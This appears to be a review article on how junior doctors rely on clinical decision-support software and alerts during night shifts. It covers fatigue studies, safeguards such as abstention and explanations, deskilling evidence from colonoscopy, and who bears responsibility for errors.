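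One doctor described logging in on ward after ward during night cover and seeing alerts about patients they had never met. They felt pressed to accept results they knew nothing about, and uneasy about ignoring them. Another felt that the alerts were clearly their responsibility at night, whereas by day they couldn't respond to everything. A third had once or twice found a seriously ill patient through an alert that no nurse had mentioned. These doctors used the same software in the same hospital, but they differed in how they understood their role on call.

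Before the intervention, doctors in their first year after graduation ignored 51% of the less serious laboratory alerts, and slightly more senior juniors ignored 38%. The researchers then emailed some of the doctors a weekly summary of their own responses. Among first-year doctors who received the summary, the share ignored fell from 53.6% to 29.2%, while in the comparison group it barely changed (47.9% to 47.0%). This is weak evidence of safer care, because clicking "accept" doesn't show that anyone treated the patient, but it does show that inexperience alone doesn't determine how juniors respond to alerts.

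Drug alerts show a similar pattern. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, where residents overrode 64% and the most senior doctors 56%. If juniors simply deferred more to computers, residents would have overridden a smaller share than the senior doctors.

One reason they didn't may be that juniors often enter decisions a senior has made. The Birmingham doctors said they sometimes overrode a warning because the consultant on the ward round had told them to go ahead. At night the decision is more often the junior's own, and an override could reflect considered judgement, haste or a habit picked up during the day. Override rates alone can't distinguish these reasons, and neither group of researchers reports the rates by time of day.

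Knowing that a radiologist will read the scan at 8 a.m. could make a resident less careful at night, or more careful for fear of being corrected. These studies don't show which is more common.

### Fatigue and time pressure

Tiredness affects the skills needed to read scans. In *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment*, Santhi, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) simulated shift work in a laboratory and found that the first night of work impaired visual selective attention, the ability to pick out what matters in a crowded scene.

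The two experiments that have tested sleep loss most directly do not support the idea that fatigue alone makes people rely more on software. However, *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, a review, states that fatigue, complexity and too many simultaneous tasks make automation complacency worse.

In one study, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They worked one session by day and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid was right every time until it gave one wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw this error by day followed the aid, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. The tired students had also spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses (22.7 seconds on average, against 19.6) and looked at more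 of the relevant readings. They seem to have known they were impaired and compensated for it.

The other experiment tested people who do this kind of work for a living. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 military personnel awake for about 24 hours while they searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects. Software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle.

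| | Rested | 00:30 | 7:00 the next morning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong circles accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct circles rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| How well confidence matched accuracy (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

With time awake, participants became worse at judging when they were right, but neither their over-reliance nor their under-reliance on the software grew. By the last session they were more confident in their false alarms than when rested, and they trusted the software less. This matters most for a system like the one in Groningen, where residents phone a radiologist only if they feel unsure. A tired resident might read scans as accurately as before but be worse at choosing which ones to ask about.

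The reassuring half of these results may well not hold in hospitals. The military participants did the rested session first and got faster with practice, from 103 minutes at the start to 73 at the end, which may have hidden some effect of fatigue. They also never did the task tired and without the software, so nobody knows whether the software protected them against fatigue. The students could verify a diagnosis with a few clicks, whereas a doctor may have to examine the patient again or order another test.

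Time pressure is the bigger difference between these studies and a ward. The tired students' extra checking slowed their responses to a side task, which had no important consequences. On a ward, it would delay care for the next patient. A Toronto resident with eight admissions to see may be just as willing to check as the students were but not have the time. The military participants had up to three hours for each search and did not face the interruptions of a ward.

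### Language models on call

Residents can consult a language model on their phones at any hour, but there is little published data on whether they do so at night. Of 81 residents who answered a national survey in *Large language model use in oral and maxillofacial surgery training*, 42 had used a language model at least once a month during the past year, seven of them daily. Most used it mainly to study, and only six mainly for clinical purposes. Only two had received any training in using one.

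Use looked similarly light in one hospital team. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of clinicians at the Mayo Clinic in the United States during a two-month trial of a general language model. At the start, 18 of 20 respondents used it, with a median of two prompts per working day. Early on they often asked it for help with clinical reasoning, and later they used it more for summaries and paperwork.

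These figures cover whole working weeks, so they don't show how many questions residents ask at night or how sick the patients in question are. Surveys also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and when a resident uses a private account, the hospital has no record to check the answers against. The Mayo respondents weren't specifically trainees.

### Reliance at night remains unmeasured

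No published study appears to have directly measured how often trainees follow right and wrong automated advice during real night shifts. The closest is *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs*, which describes an emergency department where orthopaedists read X-rays on night shifts with no radiologist on site. In February 2025 the hospital gave them software that marks possible fractures. Before the change, radiologists' later readings led the hospital to recall 31 of 13,813 patients (0.22%), compared with 27 of 14,842 (0.18%) afterwards.

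The difference was not significant (p = 0.42) and was based on few missed fractures, 16 before and 13 after. The true change could be anything from a fall of about 60% to a rise of about 60%. Recalls also don't show how much orthopaedists relied on the software. An orthopaedist might have missed a fracture by ignoring a correct mark, or by believing the software when it found nothing. The study covers orthopaedists in general, so its results don't distinguish trainees from specialists.

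Daytime reader studies can't fill the gap in evidence about night shifts, although some are well designed. Participants judge a fixed set of cases one after another, using information that somebody else has gathered. At night the trainee also has to decide which patient to see first and what to ask. Participants can usually only agree or disagree with the software, while a trainee on call can also phone someone, which may be the most important option. A trainee who is unsure about a flag and rings the consultant hasn't relied on the software too much or too little, but a study with only two choices can't record that decision.

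Software errors were also rarer on the Poitiers night shifts (eight of 164 scans) than in the mammography experiment (12 of 40), and people may check differently when errors are rare.

Daytime figures can't be reliably adjusted for the night because nobody knows whether to raise or lower them. Inexperience pushes trainees towards accepting wrong advice, sleep loss seems to make some people check more, and a queue of waiting patients leaves less time for checking. The net effect could easily differ between a quiet radiology shift and a busy medical one.

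Wrong advice is also too rare for a single hospital to study easily. The eight errors in Poitiers occurred over five months. At that rate, researchers there would need more than five years to see how residents responded to a hundred errors, or five months with a dozen similar hospitals. They can't plant errors in real patients' records to speed this up, but they could slip old scans with planted errors into a quiet hour of a real shift. This would capture the fatigue but not the pressure.

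Poitiers already collects most of what a direct study would need. The resident writes a report without the software, the software produces its own result, and a senior gives the final answer in the morning. Only the resident's opinion after seeing the software's result is missing. If the system displayed that result as soon as the resident had filed the preliminary report, and recorded what the resident then changed and whether they phoned anyone, researchers could see for each night which flags residents accepted, which they dismissed and who was right.

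## How can advice support trainees without replacing their judgement?

One safeguard against over-reliance is to show residents the software's result only after they have filed their own report, as Poitiers could do. Others change what the software displays, allow it to give no advice, or teach staff where it fails. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards on clinicians, though seldom on trainees, and some prevent one kind of error but not another.

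### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Trainees who write down their own answer before seeing the advice can compare the two, and will notice if they change their minds. Supervisors can also see from the record what the trainee could do alone. Waiting for the trainee's answer delays the advice, which matters little for a routine scan but a great deal if the software has found a bleed.

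The protection against wrong advice seems to be small. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first without help, then with a category suggested by software, and finally with both the category and a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the software. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. The suggestion sometimes appeared before the reader's own decision and sometimes after it.

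Without heatmaps, readers followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before judging. When they judged first, they abandoned a correct rating for the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 (34%). The small difference may overstate the benefit of judging first, because the 61 excludes cases in which the reader's first rating was already wrong. In the Swedish eardrum study, wrong advice also misled doctors who had already judged every photograph themselves.

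Writing down their own answer may not be enough unless trainees also have to deal with any disagreement with the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that clinicians list possible diagnoses before consulting the software and then explicitly check any conflict, but nobody has measured whether this improves their diagnoses. The record is still useful for teaching, because a supervisor can see in the morning which correct answers the trainee abandoned overnight. Pesapane's team recommends teaching sessions based on such cases.

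### Options or observations instead of a verdict

A list of options might make people think more than a single recommendation, which they may just copy. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 228 US critical care physicians, most of them experienced. Each chose the next four hours' treatment for four to six complicated sepsis patients.

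The software found the 100 most similar moments in earlier patients' care and calculated what share of those patients had died after each combination of fluid and blood pressure drugs. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see the treatment with the lowest death rate, two or three treatments with low rates, or one to three treatments to avoid. Each physician also judged one case without advice. Five sepsis experts who had not seen the software's advice rated every possible treatment, and the researchers counted a decision as optimal if it had the top rating.

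| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made the best decisions, although the recommended treatment was usually not the optimal one. Their decisions were significantly better than those of physicians who saw options to avoid, but the difference from no advice fell just short of significance (p = 0.077). The other two types of advice also did not differ significantly from no advice.

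Some physicians copied the recommendation, choosing exactly that treatment in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without advice. The increase was about the same whether the advice was good or poor. Others used the recommendation as a starting point, for example by accepting the fluid but adding a drug. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a treatment next to the recommended one were far more likely to make an optimal decision than those who chose a more distant one.

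Seven physicians wrote that the software made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me". In the group that saw options to avoid, 23 wrote that they would rather know what to do.

These results don't justify giving trainees a recommended plan. The participants were mostly academic specialists, and adapting a poor plan requires knowing which part of it is poor. A first-year doctor might accept the whole plan. However, the experiment undermines the assumption that a list of options automatically protects people's judgement. Physicians who saw options to consider also moved towards the listed treatments, whether these were good or bad.

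Software can also point to an observation and leave the conclusion to the user. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes large gains from this kind of help. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, radiologists using software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible polyps, compared with 40.4% without it.

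The review's untested explanation is that a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Marks also have an advantage for trainees, who still have to decide what the spot is. But a mark can draw attention away from other places. The British breast-screening readers found far fewer cancers than usual when the software had failed to mark them.

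### Showing uncertainty

Trainees can give the software's advice less weight if they know it is uncertain. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 British doctors, nurses and other staff what they expected from such software, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain each recommendation was. More of them strongly agreed with this request than with any other.

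There is little evidence that showing uncertainty improves decisions. In the breast-image experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, adding a probability for each class left accuracy almost unchanged. Showing uncertainty can also leave people unable to decide. One critical care physician who saw several options complained about "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

A more basic limit is that a percentage covers only the question the software was built to answer. Wysocki and colleagues tested CORONET, a tool that uses the likely severity of COVID-19 to recommend whether a patient with cancer should stay in hospital. In one invented case, it recommended sending home a man whose kidneys were failing after chemotherapy, because it doesn't consider emergencies caused by cancer or its treatment. A junior doctor might have taken a high percentage beside that advice as confidence that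 the man could safely leave, when it would have been about COVID-19. A fixed line such as "Does not check for complications of cancer treatment" would have helped more, though it would add a sentence to read.

### Letting the software abstain

Software could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that users who get no advice decide exactly as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 US hospital clinicians treating patients who were severely short of breath.

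Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. Participants judged three cases alone and then six with software that gave a separate score for each condition. The software always showed all three scores to 125 participants. For the other 134, it withheld every wrong score and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the software was wrong or withheld its score.

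| | No software | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the increase in undertreatment. For every 100 patients who needed a drug, clinicians left it out for about 11 more than they would have without the software. They seem to have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was unlikely, even though they'd had to tick a box confirming that the software might or might not suspect it. Another possible reason is that the conditions with scores came to mind more easily.

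Withholding scores raised the undertreatment rate by 13 points among the 181 participants who had never used decision support in their work, compared with two points among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. The study grouped residents with senior physicians, so it can't show whether trainees respond differently from specialists.

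Real software would do worse than this experiment suggests, because the researchers knew the right answers and could withhold every wrong score. A working tool can only withhold scores based on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would still display wrong scores whose estimated uncertainty was low. A clearer message, such as "Pneumonia: not assessed. Check for it yourself", might reduce the undertreatment by telling the user what to do, though nobody has tested this wording.

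When the software abstains, the user is left with its hardest cases, and at night that user may be a second-year trainee. The abstention message on night shifts should therefore include the phone number of the senior on call.

Withholding advice on some decisions may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 online participants to make eight personal finance decisions. The participants weren't selected as clinicians. An AI adviser answered every time for some of them, but for the others it displayed "No advice available" twice during the first six decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

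| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who rated themselves most expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two groups responded significantly differently, although the five-point fall among the less confident could be chance. Withholding advice seems to have stopped the self-rated experts from tiring of it. On questions they had first answered wrongly, those who always got advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later, while those with the selective adviser accepted 61% and then 67%. Those with the selective adviser also reported less mental effort, though in the researchers' model this explained only about two of the 15 points.

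How expert people felt predicted their response, but how accurate they were did not. Seniority is therefore a weak guide to how someone will react to silence, since some trainees feel expert and some specialists don't. The experiment can't show whether greater acceptance is good for patients, because all the advice was sound. If some of it had been wrong, the more receptive group might have made more mistakes.

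### Explaining the advice

A 2022 study by Wysocki and colleagues gives some support for the idea that explanations help users catch errors. Participants decided whether to admit ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. For the first five, they saw CORONET's score. For the other five, they also saw a chart of the findings that had most affected the score and a plot showing where the patient fell among earlier ones. In each set, the software wrongly recommended sending one patient home.

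When the software gave wrong advice, eight of the 23 participants (35%) overrode it if it came without an explanation, and 12 (52%) did so if it came with one. That is a difference of four people, and the two pieces of advice concerned different patients, whom everyone saw in the same order, so the second patient may have been easier. Decision times suggest that an explanation may reassure people who have no doubts and slow down those who already do. Participants who agreed with the software decided faster when they had an explanation (a median of 38 seconds, against 48), while those who disagreed took longer (84 seconds against 61), although this second difference was not significant.

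Later work is divided. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust without helping clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Most such explanations are approximations that a second program calculates after the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory reasons for the same prediction. Several experiments fit this warning. Explanations did not help the sleep technicians notice more of the software's errors. In the autism study, trainees who saw a suggested diagnosis and underlined text became more confident but made slightly worse decisions, though the suggestion alone could have caused that.

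In Pesapane's experiment, by contrast, readers followed wrong suggestions less often with heatmaps, in 18% of cases instead of 36%. The least experienced readers improved most, from 42% to 20%. This is the most encouraging result for juniors, but AuntMinnieEurope reports that only six people took part. Readers also saw the heatmaps in the last of three readings of the same images, so practice may have helped.

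The way the researchers created the errors could matter even more. They changed the suggested category, but the heatmap presumably still came from the software's original analysis, so a reader might notice that a harmless-looking map didn't fit an alarming category. When software makes a real mistake, its heatmap may match the wrong category, which would make the error harder to notice.

These findings may differ because an explanation helps users when it gives them something to check against what they can see for themselves, and misleads them when it only gives them reasons to agree. If so, designers should show evidence against the advice as well as for it, which the sleep tool did not do, although this would make the screen more crowded.

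### Training on known failures

General courses about AI seem to offer limited protection against wrong advice, since planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. Teaching one tool's weaknesses, such as the sleep software's trouble with sweat, may work better. Nobody has yet compared the two, and lessons about one tool go out of date when the manufacturer updates the software.

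Staff also can't learn about failures that nobody has found. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a commercial sepsis warning that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who sees one alert at a time can't discover these error rates, so the hospital has to measure them on its own patients before it can teach staff about them.

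Basic experiments are missing for some technical assistants. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, notes that no experiment has given them deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning. Advice about their training therefore draws on research in mammography, chest X-rays and pathology.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The safeguards so far concern single decisions, but a trainee also has to become a specialist who can work when the software is wrong or unavailable. With regular use of software, experienced doctors may lose skills they once had, which researchers call deskilling, and trainees who have always had help may never develop those skills.

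Researchers need different comparisons to detect lost skill and slowed learning. Suppose a specialist working without software finds polyps in 40 of every 100 patients, but in only 34 after a year of using software regularly. Testing the specialist without software before and after that year would reveal the loss. Now suppose a trainee improves from 20 to 28 during the same year. The trainee appears to be learning well, and only a comparison with trainees who worked without software and reached 36 would reveal that half of the usual progress is missing.

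*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence of skill loss, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres. In the three months before the centres introduced software that marks polyps, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the software (22.4%).

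The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. The study had no comparison centres, and once doctors had the software, the patients they examined without it may have differed from earlier patients. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

In a Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed colonoscopies without the software, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies from the trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The seven inexperienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The table shows the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

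| | Before | With software | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved significantly while they had the software, and the experienced ones did not. After the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced doctors' 36.3% overstates any lasting gain, because several of the doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the apparent gain almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change).

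For the experienced doctors, the margin of error ran from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the two studies counted different growths and the Polish estimate has a wide margin of error, so a loss of skill is possible but unproven.

The Norwegian result for inexperienced doctors offers limited reassurance. Their unaided detection hardly changed between the first and third phases, even though these were about 17 months apart on average and the doctors performed many colonoscopies in between. Either polyp detection improves little with practice at that stage, or the software interfered with learning. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it had no group of inexperienced doctors who worked without software throughout.

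Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, did make that comparison, at a hospital department in Kraków. Three doctors had used detection software throughout their training, which required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and three had not. In each doctor's next 1,000 examinations, all without the software, the first group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the second in 30.3%. The first group also took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to look carefully.

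This is the opposite of a failure to learn, but the evidence is weaker than the 6,000 patients make it look, because the comparison is between two groups of three doctors who were not randomly assigned. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points even with identical training.

Colonoscopy may also be a favourable case. The software draws a box around a spot, and the trainee immediately looks at it and learns what a polyp looks like. A language model that writes a complete list of diagnoses leaves the trainee much less to practise. The juniors who used AICare to structure their analysis may have learned that structure or may struggle without it, but nobody tested them afterwards.

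### Should radiology trainees use AI from the start?

In Britain, some radiology training schemes require trainees to pass an on-call assessment before issuing provisional reports at night. In *Radiology AI training and assessment*, Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues (2025) describe the dispute over whether trainees should have access to AI before passing this assessment. The article, written by radiology trainees and fellows, presents arguments but does not compare groups of trainees.

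The argument for delaying trainees' use of software that looks for strokes and bleeds is that they need to read many scans without help before they can judge it. In one British evaluation that Agarwal and colleagues cite, such software was wrong on 9% of scans of the brain's blood vessels. A resident who has never read these scans alone would struggle to spot the errors. Trainees will also see fewer images if software reports normal X-rays by itself and sends urgent ones to consultants, and they may form a distorted idea of what is normal.

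A department could reserve some X-rays for trainees to read without AI, but those patients would miss out on any benefit from the software. If its computer system allows, the department could instead hide the AI results from trainees and show them only to radiologists who report independently.

Supporters of early AI use argue that trainees should learn the way they will later work. They also think AI could act as a second reader, letting trainees start night duties sooner. This would relieve senior colleagues and teach trainees earlier how to prioritise urgent scans and talk to the doctors who request them.

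The argument for earlier night duties is the weaker part of the case. Software used as a second reader makes a resident safer only if the resident can tell which of them is right when they disagree. The Geneva residents were nearly always right when they disagreed with the software, but they had already trained in brain CT. Less prepared residents might have withdrawn many correct reports. Night duties teach prioritising and communication even without AI, so the benefits of adding it depend on residents starting earlier, which is the risky step.

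As a workable compromise, trainees could use AI from the start but record their own reading of every scan before the AI result appears. They would get practice, patients would get both readings, and no X-rays would have to be set aside for reading without AI. Recording an answer first gives little protection against wrong advice, so trainees would still need to show that they can read urgent scans alone before they cover nights. Agarwal and colleagues also think it reasonable to test trainees without AI at that early stage, and suggest including cases in which the AI is wrong in later examinations.

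### Support that fades as skill grows

A tool could also act as a scaffold and withdraw its support as the learner improves. For a new resident learning to read head scans, it might go through these stages:

1. The resident sees the marked area and the reasons for the mark, and a senior discusses each case.
2. The resident sees only a prompt, such as "Compare the two sides of the brain", and gets the marked area after answering.
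3. The resident answers without help, then sees the software's result and an explanation if the two disagree.

The software would still analyse every scan at every stage, so patients would keep its help as the resident improved. Only the help given before the resident answers would fade. A resident might be at the third stage for bleeds but the first for strokes, and might need to go back a stage after a long absence.

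To decide when someone is ready to move on, the tool has to measure what the person can do alone. A trainee's scores with the software are no use for this, as the Norwegian doctors' temporary gain shows. For each case, the tool would need the trainee's answers before and after the advice, and the correct answer. It could then count how many bleeds the trainee found alone, how many correct answers they abandoned and how many mistakes the advice corrected. If trainees also recorded how sure they were, the tool could check whether they knew when to ask for help.

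*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes testing clinicians' unaided skill at regular intervals, though it acknowledges that nobody knows how often to do this. Counting how often a trainee rejects the advice would be simpler, but this count would be as hard to interpret as override rates are for drug alerts.

Measuring unaided skill takes many cases. If 10% of head scans show a bleed, a resident who reads 300 scans will see about 30 bleeds. If the resident finds 27 of them (90%), their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. That range covers both a doctor who needs close supervision and one who matches the residents in Geneva. A set of old scans with known answers would give a result much sooner, though it wouldn't show how the resident reads at 4 a.m. The correct answers also have to come from someone who hasn't already read the trainee's report.

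Nobody has shown that any of the systems described so far can fade its support in this way. RadBytes, a teaching platform described by Agarwal and colleagues, uses a language model to comment on trainees' X-ray reports, based on expert-checked answers. It gives each trainee individual feedback but can't adjust its teaching to their experience or assess their confidence.

The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing fading support, because doctors in Norway and Kraków used software for a time and then worked without it. But they lost the software all at once, after a set phase or at the end of training, whether or not they were ready. To test fading, researchers would need to randomly assign trainees to fading support, constant support or no support, and then test all of them without software.

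## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

Medical students disagree about how much a doctor should check a tool that is known to help patients. Funer et al. (2024) interviewed 15 German students in their fourth or fifth year about two imaginary AI tools. One showed surgeons where to cut, and the other predicted the course of chronic kidney disease and helped plan treatment. All the students wanted evidence that such a tool improves on what doctors achieve without it. They differed over the doctor's role once that evidence exists, which the researchers describe as either "the one relying" or "the one controlling".

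| | The one relying | The one controlling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor's task | Use whatever causes the least harm on average | Check whether each suggestion suits this patient |
| If wrong advice harms a patient | The doctor isn't accountable, provided the evidence supported the tool and the patient knew the risks | The doctor is accountable for errors that a proper check would have caught |
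| What the doctor must understand | The tool's benefits and risks, and that experts have reviewed the evidence | All of that, plus the basics of machine learning, the limits of the data and how the tool reached this suggestion |

Two students clearly took the first view and six took the second, while some of the others combined the two. One student in the second group said the system could support decisions, "but ultimately, I still have the responsibility". Another student called it malpractice to trust the machine blindly.

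The relying view makes sense when the tool outperforms the doctor on similar patients. It works less well for unusual patients, such as the man with failing kidneys whom the COVID-19 tool would have sent home. The controlling view would protect him only if the doctor knew enough to notice the problem. Some students therefore thought doctors shouldn't use a tool until they have enough clinical experience to decide without it. On that view, a first-year doctor shouldn't use many of these tools alone at night, although less experienced doctors often gain the most from good advice.

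The students had worked full time in hospitals for at least five months, but they had not yet been responsible for patients. They also gave their views in 2021, before doctors began consulting language models.

*Responsibility and decision-making authority in using clinical decision support systems* (Funer, Liedtke and colleagues, 2024) reports on 27 interviews with medical students and nursing trainees. The interviewees saw responsibility, the authority to decide and professional experience as closely connected. The researchers conclude that clinicians can meaningfully take responsibility only if they have the necessary knowledge and their workplace makes it possible. Their summary does not separate the nursing trainees' views from the medical students'.

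By that reasoning, a nurse who receives a sepsis warning but can't prescribe should be responsible for what she observed and whether she passed the warning on, but not for a late antibiotic if she called the doctor and the doctor did nothing.

### A junior doctor and a wrong suggestion

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) uses a chest-pain case to show how hard it can be to assign blame. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department enters a patient's data into an AI system, following the department's guideline. She believes the system is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76% chance of condition A, 13% of condition B and 11% for eight rarer conditions combined. She treats the patient for A, but the patient has E, one of the rarer conditions, and the treatment for A is dangerous for people with E.

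Suppose this happens at 3 a.m., with her supervisor at home. Holm and colleagues explain that, under ordinary negligence principles, she is negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. They think this is too harsh in most such cases, because her working conditions and the guideline set her up to make the mistake. She may also feel that overruling the system is like overruling a senior colleague on the phone.

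The system may have been working as its maker intended. If its percentages are accurate, 24 of every 100 patients with this result don't have A. If two of those 24 have E, treating all 100 for A would help 76 patients and endanger two. Whether the doctor should have ruled out E first depends on how dangerous the treatment is and how quickly she could have checked. A line on the screen saying "Rule out E before giving this drug" would have helped her more than a more precise percentage.

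If she notices something that doesn't fit, holds back the drug and phones her supervisor, the patient is safe and nobody has reason to investigate. But if she overrides the system for another patient who does have A, the delay may cause harm, and the record will show that a junior rejected advice from a system that outperforms specialists.

| | The advice was wrong | The advice was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
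| She follows it | The patient may be harmed, but she can point to the guideline | The patient gets the right treatment |
| She overrides it | The patient avoids the wrong treatment, and probably nobody notices | The patient may be harmed, and she departed from the guideline |

A doctor worried about blame has a reason to follow a tool's advice even when she doubts it. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) suggests a fairer standard. It argues that doctors have no right to ignore a tool that leads to better decisions for patients. But they may, and sometimes must, reject its advice if they have reasons to think it isn't best for a particular patient. To do so they need information about the tool, the skill to use its advice and the freedom to depart from it.

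A junior at night may lack all three. A hospital can at least protect the freedom by telling staff that it won't blame them for an override if they recorded a sensible reason and called someone when they were unsure.

### The doctor, the supervisor, the hospital or the maker?

Practising doctors are unsure who is responsible for errors involving these systems. In *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation*, an emergency physician asked whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer should be held responsible. The law differs between countries, but the main arguments about responsibility apply widely.

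The doctor who examined the patient may be the only person who could have seen that the advice didn't fit. Holding her responsible also gives her a reason to check, but it doesn't give her skills or time she lacks. Holm and colleagues accept that a doctor who follows obviously flawed advice may be negligent, but argue that even a conscientious doctor will predictably follow some wrong advice.

If the junior phones and describes the case, the supervisor shares in the decision. A supervisor who never heard about the patient is harder to blame, especially if the software made the junior too confident to call. A supervisor who knowingly let an unprepared trainee cover the night is more responsible, though the whole department often makes that staffing decision.

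**The hospital** chose the tool, wrote the guideline and decided how many staff would be on duty. It can also count the tool's errors, which no individual doctor can. In England, according to Holm and colleagues, a patient might sue the hospital trust as the employer of a negligent doctor, or directly for failing to provide a safe system of care. A direct claim fits the 3 a.m. case better, because the main failure may have been in how the hospital organised the work. The hospital's best defence is that it relied on the maker's figures and had no way to inspect the model.

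Only the software's maker can correct it, and the maker may hear about the same error from many hospitals. But it can argue that the 76% figure was accurate, or that the hospital used the tool on patients it wasn't designed for. A patient may also struggle to prove that the maker was at fault. Holm and colleagues explain that engineers can trace every calculation in a self-learning system and still be unable to explain in words why it produced a result.

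Responsibility should depend on why the advice was wrong and who could have prevented the harm. If the software ignored a blood result that was in the record, the maker is the obvious candidate. If the hospital gave first-year doctors a tool whose instructions restrict it to specialists, the hospital is the obvious candidate. If the doctor saw an important sign and neither entered it nor acted on it, the doctor bears much of the responsibility. Several of these will often be true at once, and a court could take years to divide responsibility while the patient waits for compensation.

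### Compensation without proving fault

Countries such as New Zealand, Sweden and Denmark avoid that delay with no-fault schemes, which pay injured patients without asking who was to blame. Britain and the United States still rely mainly on negligence claims.

New Zealand's compensation scheme began in 1974 and covers all personal injuries, including those from medical treatment. Reforms in 1992 required patients to show a medical error, and a 2005 reform removed that condition. Patients now receive payment if the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given their health at the time. In return, they can't sue for damages. The scheme's staff gather the evidence, and patients can appeal against the decision. General taxation and a levy on workers pay for treatment injuries.

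Under a no-fault compensation scheme, the patient in the 3 a.m. case would not have to prove that the junior was careless or that the software was defective. Holm and colleagues argue that AI strengthens the case for such schemes because it adds another possible defendant whose mistakes are hard to trace. Staff may also report errors more freely when a report doesn't help someone sue them, and hospitals would then learn sooner where an AI tool fails.

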